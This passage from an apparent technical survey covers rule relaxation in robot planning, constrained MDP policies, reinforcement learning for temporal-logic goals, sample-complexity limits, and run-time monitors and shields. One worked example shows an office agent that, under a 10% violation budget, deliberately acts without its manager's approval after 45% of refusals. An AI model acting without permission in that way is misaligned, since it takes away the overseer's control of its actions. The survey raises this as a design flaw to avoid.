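The methods for cars assume that every movement has a known outcome. In an MDP, where outcomes are uncertain, breaking a rule may be worthwhile because it makes success more likely. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska treat breaking a rule as revising the formula, and the designer sets a penalty for replacing one proposition with another.

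The robot that carries dishes to the kitchen incurs a penalty of 1 for counting the forbidden bedroom as the common room, where it may drive, and a penalty of 10 for counting either room as the kitchen. All other substitutions have prohibitively high penalties. The product MDP contains one copy of each action for every allowed combination of substitutions, so a policy selects both the robot's movements and the substitutions. The planner then computes the best trade-offs between the probability of satisfying the revised formula and the expected penalty.

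The direct route succeeds with probability 0.6 at no cost, and the bedroom route succeeds with probability 1 at a cost of 1. A robot that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin succeeds with probability 0.8 at an expected cost of 0.5. The designer picks a point on this curve of success probability against expected cost, so the choice does not have to depend only on the costs assigned.

In a larger test, a robot with unreliable movements had to visit three regions in order without hitting an obstacle. The designer allowed empty floor to count as any of the regions, with a penalty for the substitution. Without substitutions, the robot succeeded with probability 0.36. At an expected penalty of 1.9, the probability rose to 0.88, mainly because the robot could skip the region that was hardest to reach. At 5.7 it reached 1, which the robot achieved by never leaving its starting position. A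 satisfaction probability of 1 therefore means little unless the designer also checks how the substitutions have changed the formula.

The number of copied actions grows exponentially with the number of allowed substitutions. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (Kamale, Yu and Vasile, 2025) avoids building the full product, but returns to robots whose movements have known outcomes. Users can allow both substitutions and omissions. In the paper's example, a robot has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. The penalty is 5 for buying the bread at a local bakery, 7 for buying the ice cream at the nearest shop, and 12 for leaving out the ice cream.

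The planner minimises the length of the route plus a constant times the penalties. If the constant is 1 and the supermarket has no ice cream, the robot goes to the shop as long as this adds less than 5 to its route. If it adds more than 5, the robot comes home without ice cream.

Kamale and colleagues want the planner to relax a task only when necessary, so they assign no penalty to leaving it unchanged. But the planner minimizes the sum of distance and penalty, so it may make a substitution even when the original task is possible. If the task is to buy bread at the supermarket, which has it but adds 20 to the route, and the bakery adds 4 plus a substitution penalty of 5, the planner chooses the bakery because its total is only 9. A designer who wants substitutions only in an emergency has to rank the penalties above distance or make them larger than any possible detour.

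The search also trades accuracy for speed by using a rough estimate of the remaining cost to decide which routes to explore first. On a map of New York City's roads with 378,040 nodes, it found a route for one task in 3.8 seconds, while an exhaustive search took 8.3 seconds to find one of the same length. In a smaller test, however, it chose a substitute with a penalty of 5 when one with a penalty of 3 would have given a lower-cost plan. In such cases, the robot follows the stated preferences only approximately.

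### Requiring a minimum probability

A penalty for violating a rule does not set a limit on how often violations happen. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues had already shown how to set such limits in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008). Given an MDP and several LTL formulas, each with a required probability, their algorithm finds a policy that meets all the requirements or establishes that none exists. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. The policy may need both memory and randomisation.

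In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, Xuan and Wang (2026) study planning with two co-safe formulas, a goal φ and a constraint ψ. The planner maximises the probability of satisfying φ among the policies that satisfy ψ with probability at least τ. They show that the best such policy has a simple form.

The example has five states and could describe a drone that should deliver a parcel (the goal) and pass an inspection (the constraint). Half of all runs begin in *start 1*, where the drone can deliver, which ends the run, or request an inspection. A request succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the drone in *start 1*. After the inspection, the drone returns to *start 1* and can still deliver. The other half of the runs begin in *start 2*, where the drone can either deliver or pass the inspection, and either action ends the run. The remaining three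 states are *delivered* and one *inspected* state for each start. The threshold τ is 0.9.

In *start 1*, the drone can achieve both by requesting inspections until one succeeds and then delivering. In *start 2*, it has to choose. If it picks the inspection there with probability y, the two probabilities are

P(inspection) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · y and P(delivery) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (1 − y).

The threshold requires y to be at least 0.8, so the best possible delivery probability is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6. A deterministic policy must always choose the inspection in *start 2* to meet the threshold, so its delivery probability reaches only 0.5.

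Memory matters in *start 1* because the drone is in the same state before and after its inspection. Xuan and Wang point out that no policy based only on the state and the time can guarantee both outcomes there, but the loss in probability can be very small. A drone without memory that delivers with probability 0.001 each time it is in *start 1* passes the inspection first with probability 0.99. It can then reach an overall delivery probability of about 0.595, but it needs on average about 1,000 decisions in *start 1* before it delivers, whereas ten requests are enough on average with memory.

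### Three modes and a linear program

To give the policy the memory it needs, the planner combines the MDP with one automaton for φ and another for ψ. In this double product, *start 1* before the inspection and *start 1* after it are different states. Xuan and Wang prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current product state and has three modes:

- Until either formula is satisfied, a *mixed* policy balances the two and may choose actions at random.
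- If ψ is satisfied first, the agent switches to an *optimistic* policy that maximises the probability of φ.
- If φ is satisfied first, the agent switches to a *pessimistic* policy that maximises the probability of ψ.

The switch loses nothing because a co-safe formula stays satisfied once a good prefix has occurred, so the agent's later actions can affect only the other formula. Value iteration finds the optimistic and pessimistic policies, and a linear program finds the mixed one.

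The variables of the linear program are the expected numbers of times that the agent takes each action in each state before it satisfies either formula. In the drone example, let d₁ and d₂ be these numbers for delivering in the two start states, and let i₁ and i₂ be the numbers for requesting an inspection. The drone must leave each state as often as it enters it, which gives

d₁ + i₁ = 0.5 + 0.9 · i₁ and d₂ + i₂ = 0.5.

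The program maximises the delivery probability d₁ + 0.1 · i₁ + d₂, subject to 0.1 · i₁ + i₂ ≥ 0.9. The term 0.1 · i₁ appears in both expressions because a drone that passes its inspection in *start 1* always goes on to deliver. The solution is d₁ = 0, i₁ = 5, d₂ = 0.1 and i₂ = 0.4. Dividing each number by the total for its state gives the policy. In *start 2*, the drone delivers with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

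Xuan and Wang also test a robot on a grid of 20 cells. Its goal is to visit region A and then B, and the constraint is to visit C. The corridors to B and C contain risky moves, each of which succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise traps the robot at a barrier. Reaching C takes two such moves, so no policy can meet a threshold above 0.8² = 0.64. At low thresholds, the robot visits B first and then, in its pessimistic mode, goes back for C. This takes seven risky moves and succeeds with probability 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. At higher thresholds, the robot randomly picks which corridor to enter first when it is in region A, and picks the one to C more often as the threshold rises. Solving the linear program took about 0.002 seconds per threshold.

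### One case under three methods

In the drone example, the probabilities of delivery and inspection in *start 2* cannot add up to more than 1.5, whatever the drone does. The methods all reach that limit but divide the total differently between the two tasks.

| Method | Probability of inspection | Probability of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for inspection | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strict priority for delivery | 0.5 | 1 |
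| Weighted sum, inspection worth more | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum, delivery worth more | 0.5 | 1 |
| Threshold of 0.9 for inspection | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Maximizing the probability of achieving both would not ensure that the planner chooses the inspection in *start 2*, because that probability is 0.5 there whatever the drone does.

Strict priority, like the ordered objectives used for progression, requires the designer to know only which rule matters more. But it gives the lower rule no protection when the two conflict. With inspection first, the drone never delivers from *start 2*, and it still would not if the inspection there were nearly worthless.

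A weighted sum requires a common scale for things as different as seconds on a sidewalk, metres of detour and broken dishes. Halder and colleagues report that suitable weights vary from one situation to another and that people easily misread them. In the drone example, raising the relative weight of inspection from 0.99 to 1.01 switches the drone in *start 2* from no inspections to only inspections. If the weights are equal, all the compromises tie, so no weight makes the planner aim for 0.9. A planner using a weighted sum can also choose a serious violation if it avoids a long enough detour.

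A threshold requires the designer to know what failure rate is acceptable and whether any policy can achieve it. If none can, Xuan and Wang's algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no policy. If one can, the planner uses the permitted failures wherever they help it reach the goal. Suppose the office agent whose manager refuses permission in 2/9 of all runs has the goal of acting, and may act without approval in at most 10% of runs. Etessami and colleagues' method accepts upper limits of this kind. Under the best policy, the agent deliberately acts without permission after 45% of refusals, which raises its probability of acting from 0.778 to 0.878. A designer who meant the 10% as an allowance for accidents would be unlikely to accept this policy.

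The policy also uses the whole budget, so it has no margin for errors in the model. If 60% rather than 50% of the drone's runs begin in *start 2*, the same policy passes the inspection with probability 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.88, which falls below the threshold.

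## Learning to satisfy a formula from experience (2014–2026)

A planner needs transition probabilities, or at least ranges for them, to compute a policy, but a reinforcement learning program starts without them. It tries actions in the environment or a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to raise the expected total reward. To learn a task written as a formula, the program runs the formula's automaton alongside the environment and chooses each action based on both the world state and the automaton state, as in the product MDP.

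For a co-safe formula, the simplest reward is 1 at the step when the automaton first accepts and 0 at every other step. A run that satisfies the formula then earns 1 and any other run earns 0, so the expected total is the satisfaction probability. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q of the reward still to come for every pair and action. After each step with reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way, by a factor α, towards what it has just observed:

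Q((s, q), a) ← Q((s, q), a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q((s′, q′), a′) − Q((s, q), a)].

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 1, the office agent would learn from its own requests that asking for approval first is worth about 7/9, without being told how often the manager agrees.

### Rewards from automata

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) extended the idea to full LTL in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. Their learner works on one pair of state sets from a deterministic Rabin automaton at a time, with a positive reward in the states that a run must visit infinitely often and a negative reward in those it may visit only finitely often. They stated a theorem that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for some pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close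 enough to 1 lead the learner to such a policy.

In one test, an agent on a grid of 25 cells had to visit regions A and B repeatedly and never enter C. It learned this in 600 trials of 200 steps each. In another test, the program controlled the traffic lights at two simulated intersections. Its starting policy, computed from a rough traffic model, did not satisfy the formula. The program improved the policy through experience until it often satisfied the formula.

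Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, disproved the theorem with a two-by-two grid. A robot starts in one corner and must end up staying forever in either neighbouring cell, without ever entering the fourth. Each move takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The robot is certain to succeed if it moves once and then stays put. The original proof had assumed that a single Rabin pair accounts for all successful runs, but here the two acceptable cells belong to different pairs. A learner trained to satisfy the first pair gains nothing by staying in the second pair's cell, so it moves on and risks entering the forbidden one. With p = 1/2, its probability of success drops from 1 to 2/3.

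Another flaw is that these rewards depend on how often the automaton takes accepting transitions, while the formula only requires that these transitions keep occurring forever. Suppose one policy always produces an accepting transition every ten steps. A second policy produces one at every step in half of its runs and none in the other half. On average across runs, the second policy's reward per step is five times as high, but it violates the formula in half of its runs.

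Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*, which may guess about the future once and is deterministic afterwards. For F G recharge, the guess is that the robot will always be recharging from now on, and the learner treats making this guess as an extra action. The robot can drive to a charger where it is able to stay before guessing, so it doesn't need to know how chance events will turn out. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) calls Büchi automata that suit this purpose "good-for-MDP".

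Hahn and colleagues defined a reward by letting each accepting transition end the run successfully with a small probability 1 − ζ. A run that keeps accepting forever ends this way with probability 1, while a run with only n accepting transitions does so with probability 1 − ζⁿ. They proved that the policy most likely to end successfully also maximises the satisfaction probability, provided that ζ is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the unknown environment. A run with 20 accepting transitions before a dead end has a 0.88 probability of ending successfully when ζ = 0.9, but only 0.002 when ζ = 0.9999. In one of their tests, Q-learning's estimate for such a dead end reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. At that setting, a learner sees on average 10,000 accepting transitions before it receives a reward. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications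 using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved a similar convergence result with rewards and discount factors that depend on the formula.

Tasks with a definite end can use a simpler method. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton with a reward on each transition, and it can represent any co-safe or LTLf formula. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes how a program can use the machine's full transition table to get several training examples from one step. Suppose the office agent's request succeeds while its automaton is in *start*. The program can also work out what the same event would have done in *approval seen*, *accepted* and *failed*, and add these "counterfactual experiences" to the training data, which gives it four examples instead of one. Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy, because each counterfactual experience occurs with the correct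 probability.

### A guarantee after finitely many samples

These convergence results describe what happens if training continues forever, but a designer who can train only for a limited time needs to know how good the policy is when training stops. The usual guarantee of this kind is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. After N sampled transitions, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them.

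Algorithms with PAC guarantees have long existed for discounted rewards, but Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that none exist for most formulas. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee in every environment exists exactly when the formula is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. At about the same time, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved the narrower result that no such algorithm covers all safety properties.

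The argument uses two environments with the same three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g and has to reach h, so the formula is F h. In the first environment, action a₁ leads to h with a small probability p, action a₂ leads to q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent can never leave h or q. In either environment, the best policy repeats the action that can lead to h and reaches h with probability 1.

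Until the learner has seen the agent leave g, the two environments look identical. No policy does well in both, because its probabilities of reaching h in the two environments always add up to 1. The probability of seeing no exit in N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the learner can then only guess, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of the environments. A success rate of 1 − δ in both therefore requires

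(1 − p)ᴺ / 2 ≤ δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

The table shows this number for δ = 0.05, along with how much satisfaction probability the agent loses if it always takes the wrong action.

| p | Samples needed | Loss for "eventually h" | Loss for "h within 20 steps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 1 | 0.878 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 1 | 0.182 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 0.000001 | 2,302,584 | 1 | 0.00002 |

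For "eventually h", a wrong guess always leaves the formula unsatisfied. No N works for all environments, because any N is insufficient when p is small enough.

A deadline of 20 steps removes the problem. If p is tiny, even the best policy rarely reaches h in time, so the wrong action barely lowers the chance of success. With a tolerance of 0.05, the choice matters only if p is above roughly 0.0026, and 898 samples are then enough to tell the environments apart, so the same number suffices for every p. For finitary formulas in general, Yang and colleagues reduce the task to collecting rewards over a fixed number of steps, for which an algorithm with a known sample bound exists.

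The impossibility extends from F h to every non-finitary formula. Each such formula has a trace in which some block of labels can repeat any number of times, while a continuation remains possible that gives the opposite result from repeating the block forever. Yang and colleagues turn the state g into a loop that produces this block. One exit leads to a region that repeats the block forever, and the other leads to the continuation that reverses the result. For G ¬unsafe, the loop is safe and one exit is unsafe.

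### What this means for co-safe tasks

A formula is finitary exactly when it is both co-safe and a safety property, so that every run has a finite beginning that is enough to determine whether the run satisfies or violates the formula. Of the rules in the background section, "safe at steps 0, 1 and 2" is finitary, but "not unsafe until goal", "approval, then payment" and "never unsafe" are not.

"Eventually goal" has good prefixes, but they can be arbitrarily long, so a run that has not reached the goal after a million steps may still do so. A planner that knows the transition probabilities can calculate how likely a late success is, but a learner has to discover that likelihood from runs of limited length.

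"Goal within k steps" is finitary. Written in LTL, it is goal ∨ X (goal ∨ X (… ∨ X goal)) with k uses of "next", and its automaton has to count the steps, so the product grows with k. The same applies to an agent whose runs always end after at most k steps, even if its formula contains no deadline. However, the deadline has to be one the designer actually wants, because an agent that must file a report within 50 steps may choose a hasty method that works 80% of the time over a reliable one that takes 60 steps.

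Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt and their colleagues, on the pair of environments with p between 0.1 and 0.001. More samples always raised the chance of finding a near-optimal policy, but the number needed for a 90% chance rose steeply as p fell.

The theorem covers the worst-case environment, so a learner may still find an excellent policy quickly in a particular environment. However, the designer cannot tell from the number of samples alone whether it has found one.

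### Discounting

Yang and colleagues list several ways to weaken the requirement, including changing the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition under which objectives that assign a number to each trace are PAC-learnable. An objective is *uniformly continuous* if, for every ε > 0, there is a number H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. Every such objective has a PAC guarantee on the number of samples needed. If a program can also compute the objective's value to any desired accuracy, the guarantee extends to computing time.

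"Eventually goal" fails this condition because two traces can agree for any number of steps, yet one can have value 0 and the other value 1. If reaching the goal after k steps is worth γᵏ, the values of traces that agree for H steps without reaching it differ by at most γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, this difference falls below 0.01 after 459 steps. Yang, Littman and Carbin use the condition to prove that reward machines with discounting, the objective of Bozkurt and colleagues, and a discounted variant of LTL are learnable.

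However, discounting can change which policy is best. For the delivery robot from the background section, the risky short way has a discounted value of 0.9γ. The safe long way takes at least two steps and has a value of 0.8γ² / (1 − 0.2γ), which is higher only if γ is above 0.918. With γ = 0.9, the robot would learn to risk the stairs, although the long way is better under the undiscounted formula.

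The threshold depends on the environment. If the robot leaves the hallway with probability 0.008 per attempt instead of 0.8, γ must exceed 0.9991. A designer who does not know this probability cannot tell which γ is safe. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that step-by-step translations of formulas into discounted rewards are not enough to give learning algorithms with guarantees.

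*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses rewards whose expected total approaches the satisfaction probability as the discount factor γ goes to 1. But a larger γ also gives later steps more weight. At γ = 0.9999, traces have to agree for about 46,000 steps before their values are within 0.01 of each other, so the sample guarantee weakens as the objective gets closer to the satisfaction probability.

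### A known or guessed minimum probability

A guarantee is also possible if the designer knows more about the environment. In the two-environment example, 230 samples are enough if the designer is sure that p is at least 0.01. Researchers have extended this to reachability in general with algorithms that have a PAC guarantee if the user supplies a lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability, but users seldom know such a bound.

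*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, May 2026) describes a program that starts from an assumed lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities and reduces it in stages. In stage k, the program assumes that each of these probabilities is at least 1/2ᵏ, and it also sets the tolerance and the error probability to 1/2ᵏ. It simulates runs, builds a partial model, computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of each state, and outputs a policy. If the smallest nonzero probability is 0.001, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards, because 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1,024.

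A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, any such policy whose value is within the tolerance of the best is optimal. The error probabilities of all stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy the program outputs is therefore optimal. The result also holds for full LTL, since full LTL reduces to reachability.

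The program cannot detect when it has reached that stage. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap, but for an MDP with five states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, the bound is about 10⁻²⁹. The tolerance does not drop below that until stage 97.

The experimental results were much better. On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case. On one benchmark, in which several processes compete for shared resources, the gap between the lower and upper bounds began to close only around stage 16. The program had an optimal policy long before it could prove it. The researchers could tell that the policy was optimal because they knew the benchmark's true value, which a user in an unknown environment would not know.

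### Learning with fewer episodes

A reward that comes only at acceptance is also hard to find. An agent that explores at random may never visit three regions in the right order, and so never get a reward to learn from. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin address this with simulators that can compute how a small change in an action changes the outcome. They replace true-or-false labels with gradual ones, so that the reward rises as the agent approaches a region. In their experiments, this gave up to twice the return of methods with true-or-false labels.

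*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, September 2026) describes a program that represents its uncertainty about the environment as a probability distribution over possible models, which it updates after every step. Before each action, the program samples models from this distribution and simulates many possible futures, along with the automaton state in each. An action can therefore score well because it is likely to reveal useful information. The program also gives a smaller reward for reaching intermediate automaton states, in a form that does not change which policies are optimal.

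They compared it with a model-free method, which learns the value of actions without estimating transition probabilities. The first four tasks in the table used a slippery grid of 100 cells. In the last task, a cart had to balance a pole, keep returning to a given position and avoid unsafe zones.

| Task | Bayesian method | Model-free method |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one region | 99.33% after 200 episodes | 98.11% after 200 episodes |
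| Reach two regions in order, avoid a third | 99.41% after 75 | 96.78% after 125 |
| Reach three regions in order | 99.81% after 75 | 99.50% after 125 |
| Keep visiting two regions | 4.54 rounds after 300 | 3.94 rounds after 400 |
| Balance a pole and keep returning to a position | 100% after 160 | 100% after 220 |

On several tasks the final scores are so close that the difference could be chance. The reduction in training episodes is clearer, though each episode takes more computation because of the simulated futures. On the task with three regions, the intermediate rewards and the search's use of the automaton state both matter. Without the intermediate rewards, the program satisfied the formula in 5.67% of test runs after 75 episodes and needed 175 to converge. With a search that ignored the automaton state, it reached 7.84%.

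### Formulas the agent has not seen

All these methods train a new policy for each formula. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) train a single policy that can follow formulas not used in its training. Their method, GenZ-LTL, splits a formula into subgoals of the form "reach a state with this label and avoid states with those labels". They train the policy on randomly chosen subgoals. When a user supplies a formula, a program translates it into a Büchi automaton, lists the subgoals that would bring the automaton closer to acceptance, and picks one using learned estimates of progress and safety. If the agent does not reach the subgoal within a time limit, the program tries another.

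Two design choices account for much of the performance. The learner treats the labels to avoid as a strict constraint, whereas earlier methods mostly subtract a penalty from the reward. The policy also works without the names of regions. For a robot with distance sensors for each colour, the program reduces the readings to two values, the distance to the target and the distance to the nearest forbidden region. This keeps the input small even though the number of possible subgoals grows exponentially with the number of propositions.

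Guo and colleagues tested the method in LetterWorld, a 49-cell grid with randomly placed letters, and in ZoneEnv, where a robot with continuous movements drives between coloured zones. They compared it with four earlier systems. LTL2Action gives the policy an encoding of the whole remaining formula, GCRL-LTL uses a rule of thumb to plan a sequence of subgoals, DeepLTL trains on whole sequences of subgoals, and RAD-embeddings gives the policy a numerical summary of the automaton. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied the formula. Each column averages results over four formulas, with five separately trained policies and 100 runs per policy and formula.

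| Method | LetterWorld | LetterWorld, more complex | ZoneEnv | ZoneEnv, more complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The earlier systems' performance drops most on the complex formulas, which contain longer or different combinations than those in training. GenZ-LTL handles only one subgoal at a time, so its policy encounters nothing new in a long formula. It violated the formulas in about 1% of runs or fewer.

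The agent faces new formulas built from familiar propositions, and the method assumes a labelling function that is always right. Choosing one subgoal at a time can also make a task impossible to complete. If the task is "visit red or blue, then green" and the door of the red room locks behind the robot, a robot that chooses the red room because it is nearer can no longer reach green. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail in this way on formulas that another order of subgoals would satisfy.

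### What a measured success rate shows

Testing a finished policy is easier than proving that it is close to the best one. If a policy completes 100 independent test runs of fixed length without a violation, its true violation rate in such runs is below 3% with 95% confidence. This bound holds for any transition probabilities, so the impossibility theorem does not affect it. The bound does not show whether a better policy exists, and it applies only to the formula and kind of environment tested. When Guo and colleagues made the zones larger or more numerous, the success rates of all the methods fell.

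The length of test runs also affects the results. A test can underestimate the probability of satisfying "eventually goal", because an agent that hasn't reached the goal when the run ends might have reached it later. It can overestimate the probability of satisfying "never unsafe", because the agent might have become unsafe after the run ended. Guo and colleagues also tested tasks without an end, in runs ten times as long as those in training. In ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL entered a forbidden zone in 3% to 7% of these runs, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL. If the risk stayed constant, a robot with a rate of 7% would have a 52% chance of entering a forbidden zone at least once in ten such runs in a row.

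A designer needs many test runs to show that violations are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy violates its rule in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test runs with no violations.

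## Blocking unsafe actions at run time (2017–2026)

A run-time check can prevent a trained policy from violating its rule, whereas even thousands of clean test runs can only show that violations are rare. The check examines each action the agent proposes and passes it on only if the rule permits it. Since it does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, the same program can check actions from a table of learned values, a neural network or a language model.

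### What a halting monitor can enforce

The theory of such checks comes from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that observe a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. These monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor sees only the past, and the program may stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let an unacceptable run continue on the chance that later steps will repair it. It must also reject every bad run after finitely many steps. Every violation of a rule that meets these conditions therefore has a bad prefix.

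One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A two-state automaton can enforce this. In another example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Similarly, a monitor can enforce a rule that an office agent must not pay before approval, which allows the agent never to pay, but it cannot enforce a rule that the agent must pay after approval.

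Halting the program also fails to enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program halts. Halting works if the limit counts program steps instead of seconds. Adding a deadline in seconds to "answer eventually" therefore makes it a safety property, but not one that halting can enforce.

The monitor also has to see every relevant action, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. Schneider points out that a rule about sending messages fails if the designer overlooks a way to send them. Researchers later proved that monitors that can suppress actions and insert their own can enforce some rules beyond safety. For instance, a monitor that could deliver the service itself would not need the seller's cooperation.

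### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor checking a rule on a run that will end can return one of four verdicts. The rule is *settled true* or *settled false* if no continuation can change the result. Otherwise it is *true so far* or *false so far*, depending on whether the run would satisfy the rule if it ended now. The table gives the verdicts on three rules as a run gets longer.

| Event at this step | Every request is eventually answered | An answer eventually comes | No request ever comes |
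|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | true so far | false so far | true so far |
| Request | false so far | false so far | settled false |
| Nothing | false so far | false so far | settled false |
| Answer | true so far | settled true | settled false |

The verdict on the first rule is never settled, because a new request can always arrive and an answer can always follow. A monitor that halts only when the verdict is "settled false" would never act on this rule.

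*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to read the verdicts off a DFA. An accepting state means "settled true" if it leads only to accepting states, and "true so far" otherwise. A non-accepting state means "settled false" if it cannot lead to an accepting state, and "false so far" otherwise. The automaton for the request rule has two states, *no open request* and *open request*, and each is reachable from the other.

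Building the automaton can take too long for large formulas, so Winkler and colleagues propose rewriting the formula after each step into whatever remains to be satisfied. After a request, for example, the first rule becomes "an answer eventually comes, and every later request is eventually answered". The program then tests whether any continuation could satisfy or violate the remainder. This method handled 18% more of their test cases than the automaton, although the automaton was about twice as fast where both succeeded. Running the two in parallel handled about 30% more.

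If the run may continue forever, "true so far" and "false so far" lose their meaning, and a monitor can report only true, false or unknown. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, use these three verdicts and note that the verdict on a formula does not follow from the verdicts on its parts. Suppose one rule forbids a robot ever to enter the kitchen and another requires it to enter eventually. Separate monitors for the two rules would both report "unknown" at the start, but a monitor for the combined formula would report "false" immediately.

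### Building a shield

An automaton for a rule doesn't model the environment, so a check based on it alone can come too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The paper's shield accounts for the later consequences of an action because a program computes the shield in advance from both the rule and a rough model of the environment.

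They illustrate the method with a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The program builds the shield in five steps:

1. It translates the safety formula into an automaton.
2. It takes a second automaton, the *abstraction*, which describes what the environment can do. Here this is how much the water level can change in a second. The abstraction contains no probabilities.
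3. It combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if it breaks the rule.
4. It computes the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rule whatever the environment does. The program starts with all states in which the rule is intact. It removes each state where some observation leaves the agent with no action that stays inside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes.
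5. In each state, it permits exactly the actions that lead to another state in the winning region.

The table shows the calculation near the top of the tank, where the worst case is an inflow of 2 litres per second and no outflow.

| Level | Valve | Worst case | In the winning region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | Must stay open 1 more second | Staying open reaches 100 and overflows; closing breaks the valve rule | No |
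| 96 | Must stay open 2 more seconds | Staying open reaches 98 with 1 second left; closing breaks the valve rule | No |
| 94 | Closed, may open | Opening reaches 96 with 2 seconds left; staying closed is safe | Yes, if it stays closed |
| 93 | Closed, may open | Opening reaches 95, 97 and 99, and then the valve may close | Yes, with either action |

Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but two seconds later the agent may have no action left that obeys the rules, depending on how much water flows in and out. The agent cannot control these flows while the valve has to stay open. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The complete game has 602 states.

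Every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action for each possible observation, so the shield never leaves the agent without an action. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation.

All of this holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction assumes. If water enters at 3 litres per second, which the abstraction does not allow, the construction counts the game as won by the agent, and the shield permits every action from then on. A designer who wants protection in that case has to add an alarm or an emergency procedure.

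### Learning behind a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or it can replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with an already trained agent that takes no account of the shield. But an agent trained with replacement may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

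They tested shields on five learning tasks.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | No crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds |
| Submarine in the video game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface early without divers | Not reported |
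| Water tank | No overflow, no running dry, valve settings last three seconds | Under 1 second |

The shielded agents never broke the rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding sped up learning in most experiments but left the score unchanged in Seaquest. On the larger grid, only one version found the best route. In that version, the agent ranked three actions, the shield chose the highest-ranked safe one, and the agent received no penalty for corrections.

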